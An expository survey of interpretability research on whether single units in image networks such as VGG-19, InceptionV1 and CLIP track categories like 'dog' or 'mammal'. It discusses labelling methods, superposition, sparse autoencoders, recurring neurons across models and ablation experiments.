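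This is strong evidence against the texture explanation, because the arrangement of the parts matters. But that arrangement is also part of how dogs look, so the unit could still be responding to appearance rather than to the category. Plush dogs and wolves also have eyes and a snout in the right places, and I expect both to activate the unit. *Zoom In* reports no results for either, and no figures for precision or recall.

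### Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

Another InceptionV1 unit, number 55 in layer 4e, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

The optimised images are evidence against the unit responding to only one feature that cats and cars share, such as the similar look of eyes and headlights. They contain a complete cat's head with whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny metal and corners of a car. If two bright spots were enough, adding whiskers or chrome would not help to activate the unit.

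On photographs of cats alone, this unit's activation maps could look just like those of a cat unit. It may also respond clearly more strongly to cats than to most other classes. It would fail as a cat detector because it also responds to cars. Unit 199 of VGG-19 differs because its responses to birds' heads and car wheels go in opposite directions.

Unit 4e:55 also shows a weakness in the test for a semantic response. It responds similarly to things that look very different, as a semantic unit should, and we refuse to call it semantic only because we see no connection between cats and cars. A unit that fired only on dogs and whales would be just as mixed visually, but we might call it a mammal unit because English has a word for the group. We would want to test it on other mammals, such as bats or elephants, before accepting that name. If it stayed inactive on them, it would be responding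 to two separate looks that happen to fall within one category.

Olah and colleagues suspect that networks mix features in this way to save units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method for finding such channels and splitting each into several that respond to only one concept each.

### Photographs, drawings and written words

The best candidates for semantic units come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions from the internet. Training on captions favors grouping images by meaning, because a photograph of a spider, a cartoon of one and a sign with the word "spider" may all have similar captions.

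*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes unit 244, near the end of CLIP's image encoder. The unit responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". The researchers compare it to neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs of a celebrity, to drawings of that person and to the written name. By contrast, a face unit in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly to drawings or text.

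Goh and colleagues checked 50 units from the same part of the model as unit 244, using optimised images, the photographs that activated each unit most strongly, and pictures of English words. They considered 38 interpretable, 9 polysemantic and 3 unexplained, so unit 244 is not an isolated case.

The researchers' most careful test was of a unit for Donald Trump. They collected about 650 images across the unit's range of activation, and a person sorted them into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. Among images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. Photographs of close associates such as Mike Pence also activated the unit, but less. The researchers warn that this kind of test measures precision, not recall. Most images give activations near zero, so any pictures of Trump that the unit misses would be hard to find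 among them.

CLIP also has units for broader categories. Goh and colleagues built a simple ImageNet classifier that used about three CLIP units per class. In it, a dog unit counted as evidence for huskies, papillons and cocker spaniels, and a bird unit for eagles, magpies and albatrosses. CLIP's image encoder had not been trained on ImageNet's labels or on WordNet. However, another unit responded to underwater scenes and supported a group of water-related classes. A network that groups animals by surroundings in this way might well put a dolphin with the fish.

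These units easily pass the first half of Kreiman's tennis test, because they respond to both a spider and the word "spider", which look nothing alike. The link between the two can only come from how people use the word, even if the written word is also a shape and the unit merely responds to several shapes.

Some units respond to different things whose names look alike. One fires for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues suspect that such units first respond to the superficial similarity between the words, and then come to respond to everything associated with each word. Many other units also respond to associated things. A unit for Barack Obama, for example, also responds to Michelle Obama. The researchers therefore prefer to describe them as units for topics, and they worry that the term "concept neurons" would lead people to read too much into them.

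The response to text also makes CLIP easy to fool. OpenAI describes a finance unit that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and writing that string across a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks work by printing a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which changed about 7–8% of the pixels:

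| Text on the picture | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

These rates are for CLIP's final answer, which depends on many units, but the success of "meow" shows how a semantic response can interfere with detection. Only the word's meaning connects it to cats, since it neither looks like a cat nor names one. A unit that responds to both cats and the word "meow" would match the meaning of "cat" more closely than a unit that responds to whiskers and fur, but it would be worse at detecting whether a picture contains a cat.

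## How many units track a category, and is the single channel the right place to look?

Researchers chose CLIP's spider unit, InceptionV1's dog-head unit and VGG-19's neuron 445 because each looked striking, so these cases do not show how common such units are. Several groups have therefore tried to label every unit in a layer. They found plenty of units for dogs, cars or lamps, usually several per category, and many others that nobody could name. A category could also correspond to a mixture of units, in which case the single unit would be the wrong thing to label.

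### Fifteen dog units in one layer

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) introduced the 60-image test that Gale and colleagues later criticised. The paper compared two networks with the same design, close to AlexNet's. One had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other had learned 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any object labels.

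For each unit, online workers looked at the 60 images that activated it most, with everything outside the active region hidden. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 45 of the 60 images, and the rest had no reliable label.

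The last convolutional layer has 256 units. In the ImageNet network, 15 of them detected dogs, and several more detected parts of dogs, such as legs. In the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 that detected buildings, nine that detected people and six that detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded most to a particular type of lamp, and the people units differed in the size or activity of the people they detected.

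A category can therefore have several units that each respond to part of it. Such a unit would have high precision and low recall for the whole category, which is roughly what Gale and colleagues found for their monarch butterfly unit. This network has 15 candidates for "the dog unit", and perhaps none of them responds to all dogs.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why some objects have units and others don't. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object is in photographs of scenes, but at 0.84 with how often it is the most useful object for recognising a scene. If the same holds for ImageNet, a mammal unit is more plausible the more it would help the network narrow down the 1,000 classes.

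The survey also measured the region of an image that actually affects a unit, by covering small patches of each image at about 5,000 positions and recording how the activation changed. In the last convolutional layer, this region was about 70 pixels wide on average, although the receptive field is 195 pixels wide. A red spot on an activation map may therefore be a better guide to the cause of the response than the size of the receptive field suggests.

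### Comparing areas instead of asking people

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with photographs whose pixels were already labelled. The collection, Broden, has 1,197 labels, ranging from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, the method finds the positions where activation is in the unit's top 0.5% and compares them to the area of each label. The unit gets the label with the highest intersection over union (IoU), if that IoU is above 0.04.

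That is a low bar. If the active area and the labelled area are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that they share only 8% of their area. The best dog units are well above it. On the project page for *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) list the two best dog units in each of three networks trained on 365 kinds of scene:

| Network | Best dog unit | IoU | Second-best dog unit | IoU |
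|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1573 | 0.216 | 1718 | 0.193 |
| GoogLeNet | 750 | 0.203 | 437 | 0.108 |
| VGG-16 | 142 | 0.205 | 491 | 0.112 |

By the same calculation, the best units share about a third of their area with the dogs, which is quite impressive for networks trained without a "dog" label.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, reports how many units people could describe in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Some raters wrote descriptions and others checked them.

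| Layer | Units | Colours, textures, materials | Parts, objects, scenes | No valid description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 | 2 | 39 |
| conv2 | 256 | 100 | 26 | 130 |
| conv3 | 384 | 110 | 137 | 137 |
| conv4 | 384 | 100 | 158 | 126 |
| conv5 | 256 | 43 | 151 | 62 |

About a quarter of the units in the last layer and about half of those in the second layer had no valid description. For units that had one, the raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels for conv5 and 91% of the labels people wrote. Of the 151 units in the bottom row, 114 were object units. The 2014 survey counted 141 object units in the same layer of a network with the same design, so the count depends on the procedure.

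To compare networks, the researchers counted the different labels that matched at least one unit in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained on scenes had more than those trained on ImageNet. This count favours networks with many units. VGG had the most relative to its number of units, so VGG-19 is probably a comparatively good network in which to look for units like 445.

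Networks trained without labels mostly developed texture units. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour units, presumably because its input contained no colour.

A unit's label also depends on the threshold above which its values count as active. One unit matched "horse" at the usual threshold but "brown" at a lower one, because it responded most strongly to horses and more weakly to brown things in general. A map that shows weak responses could make such a unit look much less specific to horses.

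A later study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), used an image-labelling program with 1,825 concepts instead of hand-labelled pixels. Units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16 matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched more parts (25) but only 28 kinds of object. These figures count concepts, and several units can match the same one, so anywhere from 0 to 419 of the last layer's 512 units could lack a label.

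The researchers tested one of these units, number 150, which Network Dissection had labelled "airplane", on ImageNet photographs not used in training. They applied a single threshold to the maximum of the unit's activation map and could separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so, like informedness, it ignores the base rate. If both are 85.6%, only about 1% of the images above the threshold would show an aeroplane. The unit clearly carries information about aeroplanes, but it would be a poor aeroplane detector on ImageNet.

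### A dog unit that became a waterfall unit

Zhou, Bau and colleagues also retrained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet to recognise scenes. Unit 15 had detected white dogs, but during retraining its best label changed to "white", then "crystalline", and finally "waterfall". Two other dog units, 136 and 144, came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures.

Of the layer's 256 units, 139 kept their label. The researchers sorted the 117 changes by what the old and new labels had in common:

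| What stayed similar | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing clear | 8 |

The old and new labels shared a visual feature in 82% of the changes, and mainly shared a type of object in only 11%. This supports the idea that many "dog" units respond to visual features that dogs happen to have. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the groups overlap (a dog and a horse are similar in both shape and type) and because retraining changes the unit's weights. For example, the white-dog unit may have responded to more than whiteness before retraining.

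What a unit detects can also change during ordinary training. In an AlexNet learning scenes from scratch, unit 74 first detected roads and later cars, and unit 108 first detected roads and later aeroplanes.

### Checking labels on new photographs

A label chosen as the best match for one set of images may fail on another. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) therefore tested their labels on photographs from Google Images. They examined the 64 units of a fully connected layer in a ResNet50V2 trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. To label each unit, a program compared the images that activated it strongly with those that barely activated it, then searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for a term that separated the two groups.

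The program labelled unit 1 "cross_walk". Of 186 new pictures of crosswalks, 165 (88.7%) activated the unit, but 28.9% of the pictures collected for the other labels also activated it. As in the study with the "snowy mountain" unit, the researchers confirmed a label if at least 80% of its new pictures activated the unit. They confirmed 20 labels and failed to confirm 30. The remaining 14 units were never active.

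The standard is too generous. The label "central_reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway) passed because 95.5% of its pictures activated the unit, although 85.0% of the other pictures did too. The reported values also don't fit the definition of activation in the study's tables, which is reaching 80% of the unit's maximum. For a unit labelled "shower_stall, cistern", 54% of other pictures counted as activating it, although their median value was only 0.32. The threshold must therefore have been at most about 0.32, while the median for the unit's own category was 5.34. Apparently almost any response above zero was enough. The mean values are more convincing. Unit 1 averaged 4.17 on a second batch of crosswalk pictures and 0.67 on other pictures.

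Dalal and colleagues also took labels from the language model GPT-4 and a tool called CLIP-Dissect. GPT-4 labelled unit 1 "Street Scene", and 92.1% of new street-scene pictures activated the unit, as did 29.9% of other pictures. So the test confirmed both a narrow and a broad name for the same unit, with almost the same figures. This is the problem of nested categories again, since most pictures of crosswalks are also pictures of streets.

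The number of unlabelled units also depends on the method. GPT-4's labels passed for 27 units and CLIP-Dissect's for 8. Together, the three methods confirmed at least one label for 33 of the 50 active units and none for the other 17. Many of GPT-4's labels were for scene types the network was trained to recognise, such as "Kitchen" and "Bathroom".

### Single units against random mixtures

A layer with 256 units gives 256 values at each position of its map. Any weighted sum of these values, which researchers call a direction, could track a category just as a single unit can. Oikarinen and colleagues count anything that gives one number per input as a unit, including directions, so the measures of selectivity described earlier also work for directions.

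*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) claims that random directions in a network's higher layers are as meaningful as single units. If this were true, unit 445 would not be special, and a random mixture of VGG-19's channels might give equally good maps.

Bau and colleagues tested the claim by rotating a layer, which means replacing its units with mixtures of them. Suppose a layer has only two units, one for dogs and one for wheels. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new units:

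```
a  =  (dog + wheel) / √2
b  =  (wheel − dog) / √2
```

Unit *a* now responds to both dogs and wheels. The rotation loses no information, because (*a* − *b*) / √2 equals the dog unit's value. The next layer could undo the rotation with suitable weights and give the same results as before.

The researchers randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones, with random weights of about 1/16 in size. Network Dissection then matched 80% fewer labels than before. It should have matched about as many if random directions were as meaningful as units. Smaller rotations, which left the new units closer to the old ones, caused smaller drops. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and the number of labels dropped in both.

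They also retrained the upper layers of a scene network on rotated and unrotated values, and reached almost the same accuracy (51.7% and 51.9%). A network can therefore work equally well with units that match far fewer labels, so it is a little surprising that meaningful units develop at all. One likely reason is the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and so treats single units differently from mixtures of units.

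The rotation experiment also suggests why random directions can look meaningful. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most strongly activated the best mixture looked highly consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit. Judging a direction by its strongest images makes it look better than it is, as Gale and colleagues found for units.

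This is strong evidence that single units are better than random directions, but not that they are better than well-chosen ones. In Saha and colleagues' study, weighted combinations worked far better than groups of units, and HINT's mammal classifier is also a combination.

### More features than units

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small network with 224 filters that sorts pictures into ten classes. They counted 24 selective filters for deer and between 29 and 57 for each of the other classes. These counts add up to at least 24 + 9 × 29 = 285, which is more than 224, so some filters must be selective for more than one class. Recognizing a class in this network also depends on a group of filters rather than on one.

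The usual explanation for units with several roles is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Here is an imaginary layer that stores three features in two units:

| Feature in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Wheel | −1 | 0 |
| Window | 0.5 | −0.87 |

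Unit 1 has the same value for dogs and windows, so on its own it would look polysemantic, like the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. But the next layer can still distinguish them. To detect a dog, it multiplies unit 1's value by 0.5 and unit 2's value by 0.87, then adds the results. This gives 1 for a dog and −0.5 for a wheel or a window, and a ReLU then sets the negative values to 0.

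Superposition works less well when several features appear together. If a picture contains both a dog and a wheel, the two units have the values −0.5 and 0.87, and the sum for "dog" is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

If a network stores "mammal" in this way, no single channel will track the category, however carefully one measures its selectivity, but a direction in activation space could still track it cleanly.

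### Looking for the directions

Sparse autoencoders, which came up earlier, try to find such directions without being told what they stand for. An autoencoder computes its features from a layer's values and then rebuilds the values from the features:

```
f   =  ReLU(E · x + b)
x'  =  D · f

penalty  =  |x − x'|²  +  λ · (sum of all features in f)
```

Here *x* is the list of the units' values, *f* is the list of features, *x'* is the rebuilt list, and *E*, *b* and *D* are numbers that training adjusts. The first part of the penalty makes the rebuilt values accurate. The second part keeps feature activity low, and λ sets its weight. Some autoencoders instead limit how many features can be active at once.

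In the example with three features, an autoencoder could rebuild a dog picture's values from the dog feature alone. Adding equal amounts of all three features would not change the result, because their directions cancel out, but it would raise the penalty. The penalty therefore favours using the dog feature alone.

The features Olson and colleagues found in DINOv2 suggest that this can work for small groups of animals, such as whales, but they provide little evidence for a single "mammal" feature.

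*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes further limits of autoencoders. Training does not have a unique solution, so two autoencoders trained on the same layer can give different features. Each feature must also be a single direction, but some concepts may need several directions or a curved arrangement. Features for golden retrievers, dogs in general and animal scenes would also appear in the same unordered list, with nothing to indicate that one contains another.

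The last point is fair but not decisive, since researchers such as Olson and colleagues can place the features in a hierarchy afterwards. The lack of a unique solution is more worrying, because if one autoencoder has a mammal feature and another doesn't, it's unclear whether the underlying network has one.

Tang and colleagues instead propose a small three-layer network on top of CLIP's output. They sort ImageNet's classes into about 300 coarse categories and give each category its own neurons, trained only on that category's pictures and on mixtures that contain them. In their examples, a neuron in the first layer responds to eggnog, one in the second to fastenings such as chains and padlocks, and one in the third to pictures with water in the background.

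In ratings by two language models, the proposed descriptions fitted about 83% of the images that most strongly activated the neurons. The researchers had first selected the neurons whose strongest images were most alike, so this figure does not show how common such neurons are. The training also uses the coarse categories as labels, so a canine neuron produced by this method would be weak evidence that CLIP had formed the category itself.

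### Units that recur across networks

Another way to find meaningful units is to look for ones that recur in a separately trained network. If two networks both develop a unit with the same responses, the unit probably reflects something in the pictures rather than an accident of training. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, call these units Rosetta Neurons and ask how their number changes as networks grow.

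All the networks in the study are transformers, so the results may not apply to convolutional networks such as VGG-19. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them together. Each of its neurons gives one value per patch, and these values form an activation map much like a convolutional channel's.

To compare two models, the researchers showed both the same pictures and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other, across all patches. Two neurons counted as a match if each had its highest correlation with the other. For vision, they matched image-recognition models from three families (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio) with models that generate images. They used 50,000 generated pictures, spread evenly over the ImageNet classes. In a check on two recognition models, generated pictures gave about 93% as many matches as real ones.

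The number of matches, *R*, followed a power law in the number of neurons, *N*:

```
R  =  c · N^α        with α between about 0.5 and 0.7
```

The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, a factor of 15. With these exponents, the number of Rosetta Neurons grows by a factor of about 4 to 7 over that range, so their share falls to between 26% and 44% of what it was. Language models with up to 30 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend, so the matching procedure alone does not produce the pattern.

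The fits are close, but each vision curve has only three to five points. The larger recognition models were also paired with different kinds of image generator than the smaller ones, so size was not the only difference. DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training forces the intermediate layers to stay similar to their earlier state.

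They explain the power law by competition between features. Suppose the *r*-th most useful feature has importance *r*^−β, with β greater than 1. Let *s* be its isolation, which measures how far the feature dominates its best neuron compared with everything else mixed into that neuron. The network divides a limited amount of isolation among the features:

```
maximise     Σ r^−β · log(1 + s)

subject to   Σ s  ≤  κ · N
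```

Because of the logarithm, more isolation benefits a badly mixed feature more than one that is already clear. In the best allocation, a small increase in isolation has the same benefit for every feature that receives any. This requires 1 + *s* = (*r*₀/*r*)^β, where *r*₀ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero. The total isolation then grows as *r*₀^β, and since the limit on this total is proportional to *N*, the number of isolated features grows as *N*^(1/β).

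If β is 2, for example, a network with four times as many neurons isolates only twice as many features. The rest of the extra capacity makes the already isolated features even cleaner. The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the researchers did not measure the importance of real features.

The model also predicts that as networks grow, Rosetta Neurons should become cleaner while other neurons become more mixed on average. To test this on images, the researchers gave a language model, GPT-5.4, the 20 pictures with the highest average activation for each neuron, along with their activation maps, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. They tested 500 Rosetta Neurons and 500 others at each size of OpenCLIP. As size increased, the share judged to have a single meaning rose among the Rosetta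 Neurons and fell among the others. DINOv2 and the image generators showed the same pattern.

A separate test checked how reliable GPT-5.4 is as a judge. From a neuron's top 20 pictures, it predicted which of ten new ones would activate the neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But five of the ten were the neuron's next-strongest pictures and the other five came from the weaker half of the collection, so the test left out everything in between. A neuron could seem to have one meaning on its top 20 pictures and still respond moderately to many other things.

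"Single meaning" also covers much more than categories. The instructions to GPT-5.4 gave striped patterns and curved edges as examples of acceptable features, so a neuron that responds to fur would qualify just as easily as one that responds to mammals. Dravid and colleagues point out that the verdict can also depend on the level of description. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is "mammal" but two if each species is its own category.

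Their best evidence that a single neuron can follow a category comes from text. They used one Rosetta Neuron from the language model Pythia-6.9B, which responded to JavaScript, to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in six programming languages. Only about 6% of the collection was JavaScript, yet the neuron reached an F1 score of 0.98. A JavaScript neuron from the same layer that was not a Rosetta Neuron scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection. The researchers made the task easier by selecting as many functions as they knew were JavaScript, so they didn't have to choose a threshold. Still, every function had a label, so this result, unlike GPT-5.4's verdicts, does not depend only on the neuron's strongest examples.

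## Does the network need such a unit to recognise the category?

A unit can follow a category closely without contributing to the network's answers. If the later layers multiplied its output by zero, its activation maps would look the same, but the network would give the same answers without it. *Representation with a capital ‘R’* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle) distinguishes information that a system encodes from information that it uses. For example, an experimenter can work out from the activity of face-selective neurons whether someone is looking at a house or a chair, but the brain may not use those neurons to recognise houses or chairs.

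The researchers also fitted two models of a face-selective brain region, both built from the same layer of AlexNet. The models predicted the region's activity about equally well, but switching off the 1% of units with the largest weights in each model reduced AlexNet's accuracy on different classes. The correlation between the two patterns of loss was only 0.149.

### Switching a unit off

Switching units off to see what goes wrong is called ablation, or lesioning. For one channel, the procedure is simple:

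1. Run the intact network on test images and record its accuracy for each class.
2. Replace the channel's activation map with zeros on every image and leave all the weights in later layers as they are.
3. Run the same images again and calculate the loss of accuracy for each class.
4. Do the same with other channels of the layer, or with random groups of equal size, for comparison.

Some researchers replace the map with its mean over many images instead of zeros. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that this did more damage than zeroing it, probably because zero is a common value for a selective unit. Suppose a unit averages 9 on dogs, which make up 11.8% of ImageNet's validation images, and 0 on everything else. Setting it to zero affects only the dog images. Setting it to its mean, about 1, affects those too, and also adds a weak dog signal to every other image.

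Testing every unit this way takes many runs. For vision transformers, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) instead estimates the effect of replacing a unit's value with its mean. It multiplies the value's distance from the mean by the rate at which a class score changes with that value.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues switched off single units in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared how much the network's overall performance fell with each unit's selectivity, which they measured with the index that Gale and colleagues later called CCMAS.

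Selective units were no more important than others. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units mattered less, though this came almost entirely from the early layers. There was no relationship in the later layers.

The researchers also found that networks that perform well on new images depend less on single units. Networks that had to memorise random labels lost accuracy faster as the researchers removed more units. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying networks through such units could be misleading.

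This result is weak evidence about a unit for a broad category, because the index compares one class with all the others. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A perfect animal unit, with a value of 1 for those six classes and 0 for the rest, would have an index of only (1 − 5/9) / (1 + 5/9), or 0.29, and would count as one of the less selective units. Morcos and colleagues point out that they tested selectivity for classes and not for features.

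### A bed unit and a youth hostel

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy in particular classes even when overall accuracy barely changes. One example is unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The unit responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

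These figures are compatible because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall loss is the average of the losses in each class. Youth hostels and bedrooms lost a combined 38 points, which is 0.1 points when averaged over 365 classes.

Like the bed unit, many units mattered to particular classes. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, and when they removed ten, it fell by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

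They also confirmed the earlier finding that selective units matter less to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class, so both groups were right about what they measured.

Removing any unit will hurt some class most, if only by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units for comparison. The worst losses were smaller. They also trained a classifier to predict which class would suffer most, based on how well the unit matched various visual concepts. It was right for 38.7% of the units in networks it had not been trained on, far better than guessing among 365 classes. What a unit responds to is therefore evidence of what the network uses it for.

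But both measures could miss a unit for a broad category. Suppose that removing an animal unit lowers accuracy on each of ImageNet's 398 animal classes by half a percentage point. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.2 points, as it did for the bed unit, but no class would stand out, because half a point is a quarter of an image when a class has 50 validation images. The loss would show up only in the average over all animal classes, as about 100 extra mistakes on 19,900 images.

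### Removing the units behind "ski resort"

Bau and colleagues looked for the units that matter to a class, whatever their labels. They switched off each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16 and ranked the units by the damage to the class. They ranked them on training images and measured the effect of removing whole groups on separate images, so that lucky picks would not inflate the results. These are the results for ski resorts:

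| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column shows balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Guessing would give 50% in that column and 0.27% in the last. If the intact network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means that it recognises about 7%.

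Results for the other classes were similar. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, and keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because balanced accuracy can stay fairly high even when a network applies a label too widely. A network left with mostly snow and mountain units might label many other scenes as ski resorts. If it identified 95% of the ski resorts but also gave that label to 40% of the other scenes, its balanced accuracy would still be 77.5%.

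The four most important units for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, trees and houses, and none of them is a ski resort unit. The network seems to recognise the class by combining units for things that other scenes also contain. Bau and colleagues also found that units that mattered to many classes matched visual concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none. This makes it more plausible that a network would use a unit for a broad category if it had one.

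### Selective but barely active

Some highly selective units seem to be dispensable. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal-sized groups by how much more active they were on one class than on others, and by how active they were in general. It then removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of its answers.

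In AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active harmed recognition the most. In one layer of AlexNet, this lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, whereas the junco, a small bird, never fell more than 60 places in any layer. Removing other groups of selective units made little difference. This may explain part of the result from Morcos and colleagues, since a unit can score perfectly on their index even if it is barely active and adds almost nothing to the next layer.

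Hayne and colleagues also examined units that are less active on a class than on everything else. A classifier could use these units to identify the class, but removing them did not stop the network from recognising it. A simple explanation is that removing a unit that already outputs zero on pictures of dogs changes nothing on those pictures. Such units can also rank high in HINT, so neuron 445's first-place rankings do not show that VGG-19 would recognise mammals any worse without it.

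More recent work on faces also found that a unit's selectivity is loosely related to how much the network uses it. Lado and Dobs used four tests to find face units, and even the best test had a correlation of only −0.29 with a ranking of channels by how much damage their removal caused.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos describe two weaknesses of ablation in *Selectivity considered harmful*. If several units do the same job, removing one has little effect, even if the job is essential. Ablation also tests a network whose other weights developed with the removed unit in place, so it cannot show whether a network has to develop category-selective units at all.

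They therefore changed the training. The usual penalty for wrong answers got a second term:

```
penalty  =  classification penalty  −  α · (average selectivity index)
```

With a negative α, selectivity raises the penalty, so training makes the units less selective. With a positive α, it makes them more selective. The researchers left the output layer out, since its units have to be selective, and trained 20 networks for each setting. Here are the results for negative α:

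| Network | Images | Reduction in selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | none |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 20-fold | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | about −1 point |

ResNet18's best accuracy was 53.60%, compared with 51.57% after ordinary training. Making the units more selective lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 ResNet18 reached only about 25%.

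The selectivity might have moved from single units into combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective weighted combinations. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty on selective units increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Those layers could therefore still separate classes using combinations of units.

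This is good evidence that image networks develop more class selectivity than they need. It does not show that a particular unit could be removed from a trained network without harm, because the network may have come to depend on that unit during training.

The experiment also doesn't rule out a large number of animal units. After the 2.5-fold reduction, the average index in ResNet20 was about 0.09. The average would also be about 0.09 if 30% of the units were perfect animal units, with an index of 0.29 each, and the rest responded equally to every class.

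Selective units may also matter more early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that they appear in the first few passes through the training images, and that removing them at that stage harms the network more than removing them later.

### Sixteen units are enough for faces

In some networks, no particular unit seems to be necessary. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied a network that describes each face with the values of 512 units. They tested how well random subsets of these units could identify 3,531 people.

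| Units kept | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so even two randomly chosen units do better than chance. The units are not copies of one another, since 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in absolute value. Each unit carries some information about everyone, and on average 69% of the variation in a unit's value came from differences between people.

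Gender, a much broader category than identity, accounted for only 0.45% of the variation in the average unit, yet a classifier that used all 512 units predicted it correctly for 91.1% of the images. Parde and colleagues needed far more units to predict gender than to identify people. An image network might also spread information about "animal" across many units.

This test is easier for the network to pass than ablation, because it compares faces directly by the remaining units' values. In an ablation, later layers still use weights learned when all the units were present.

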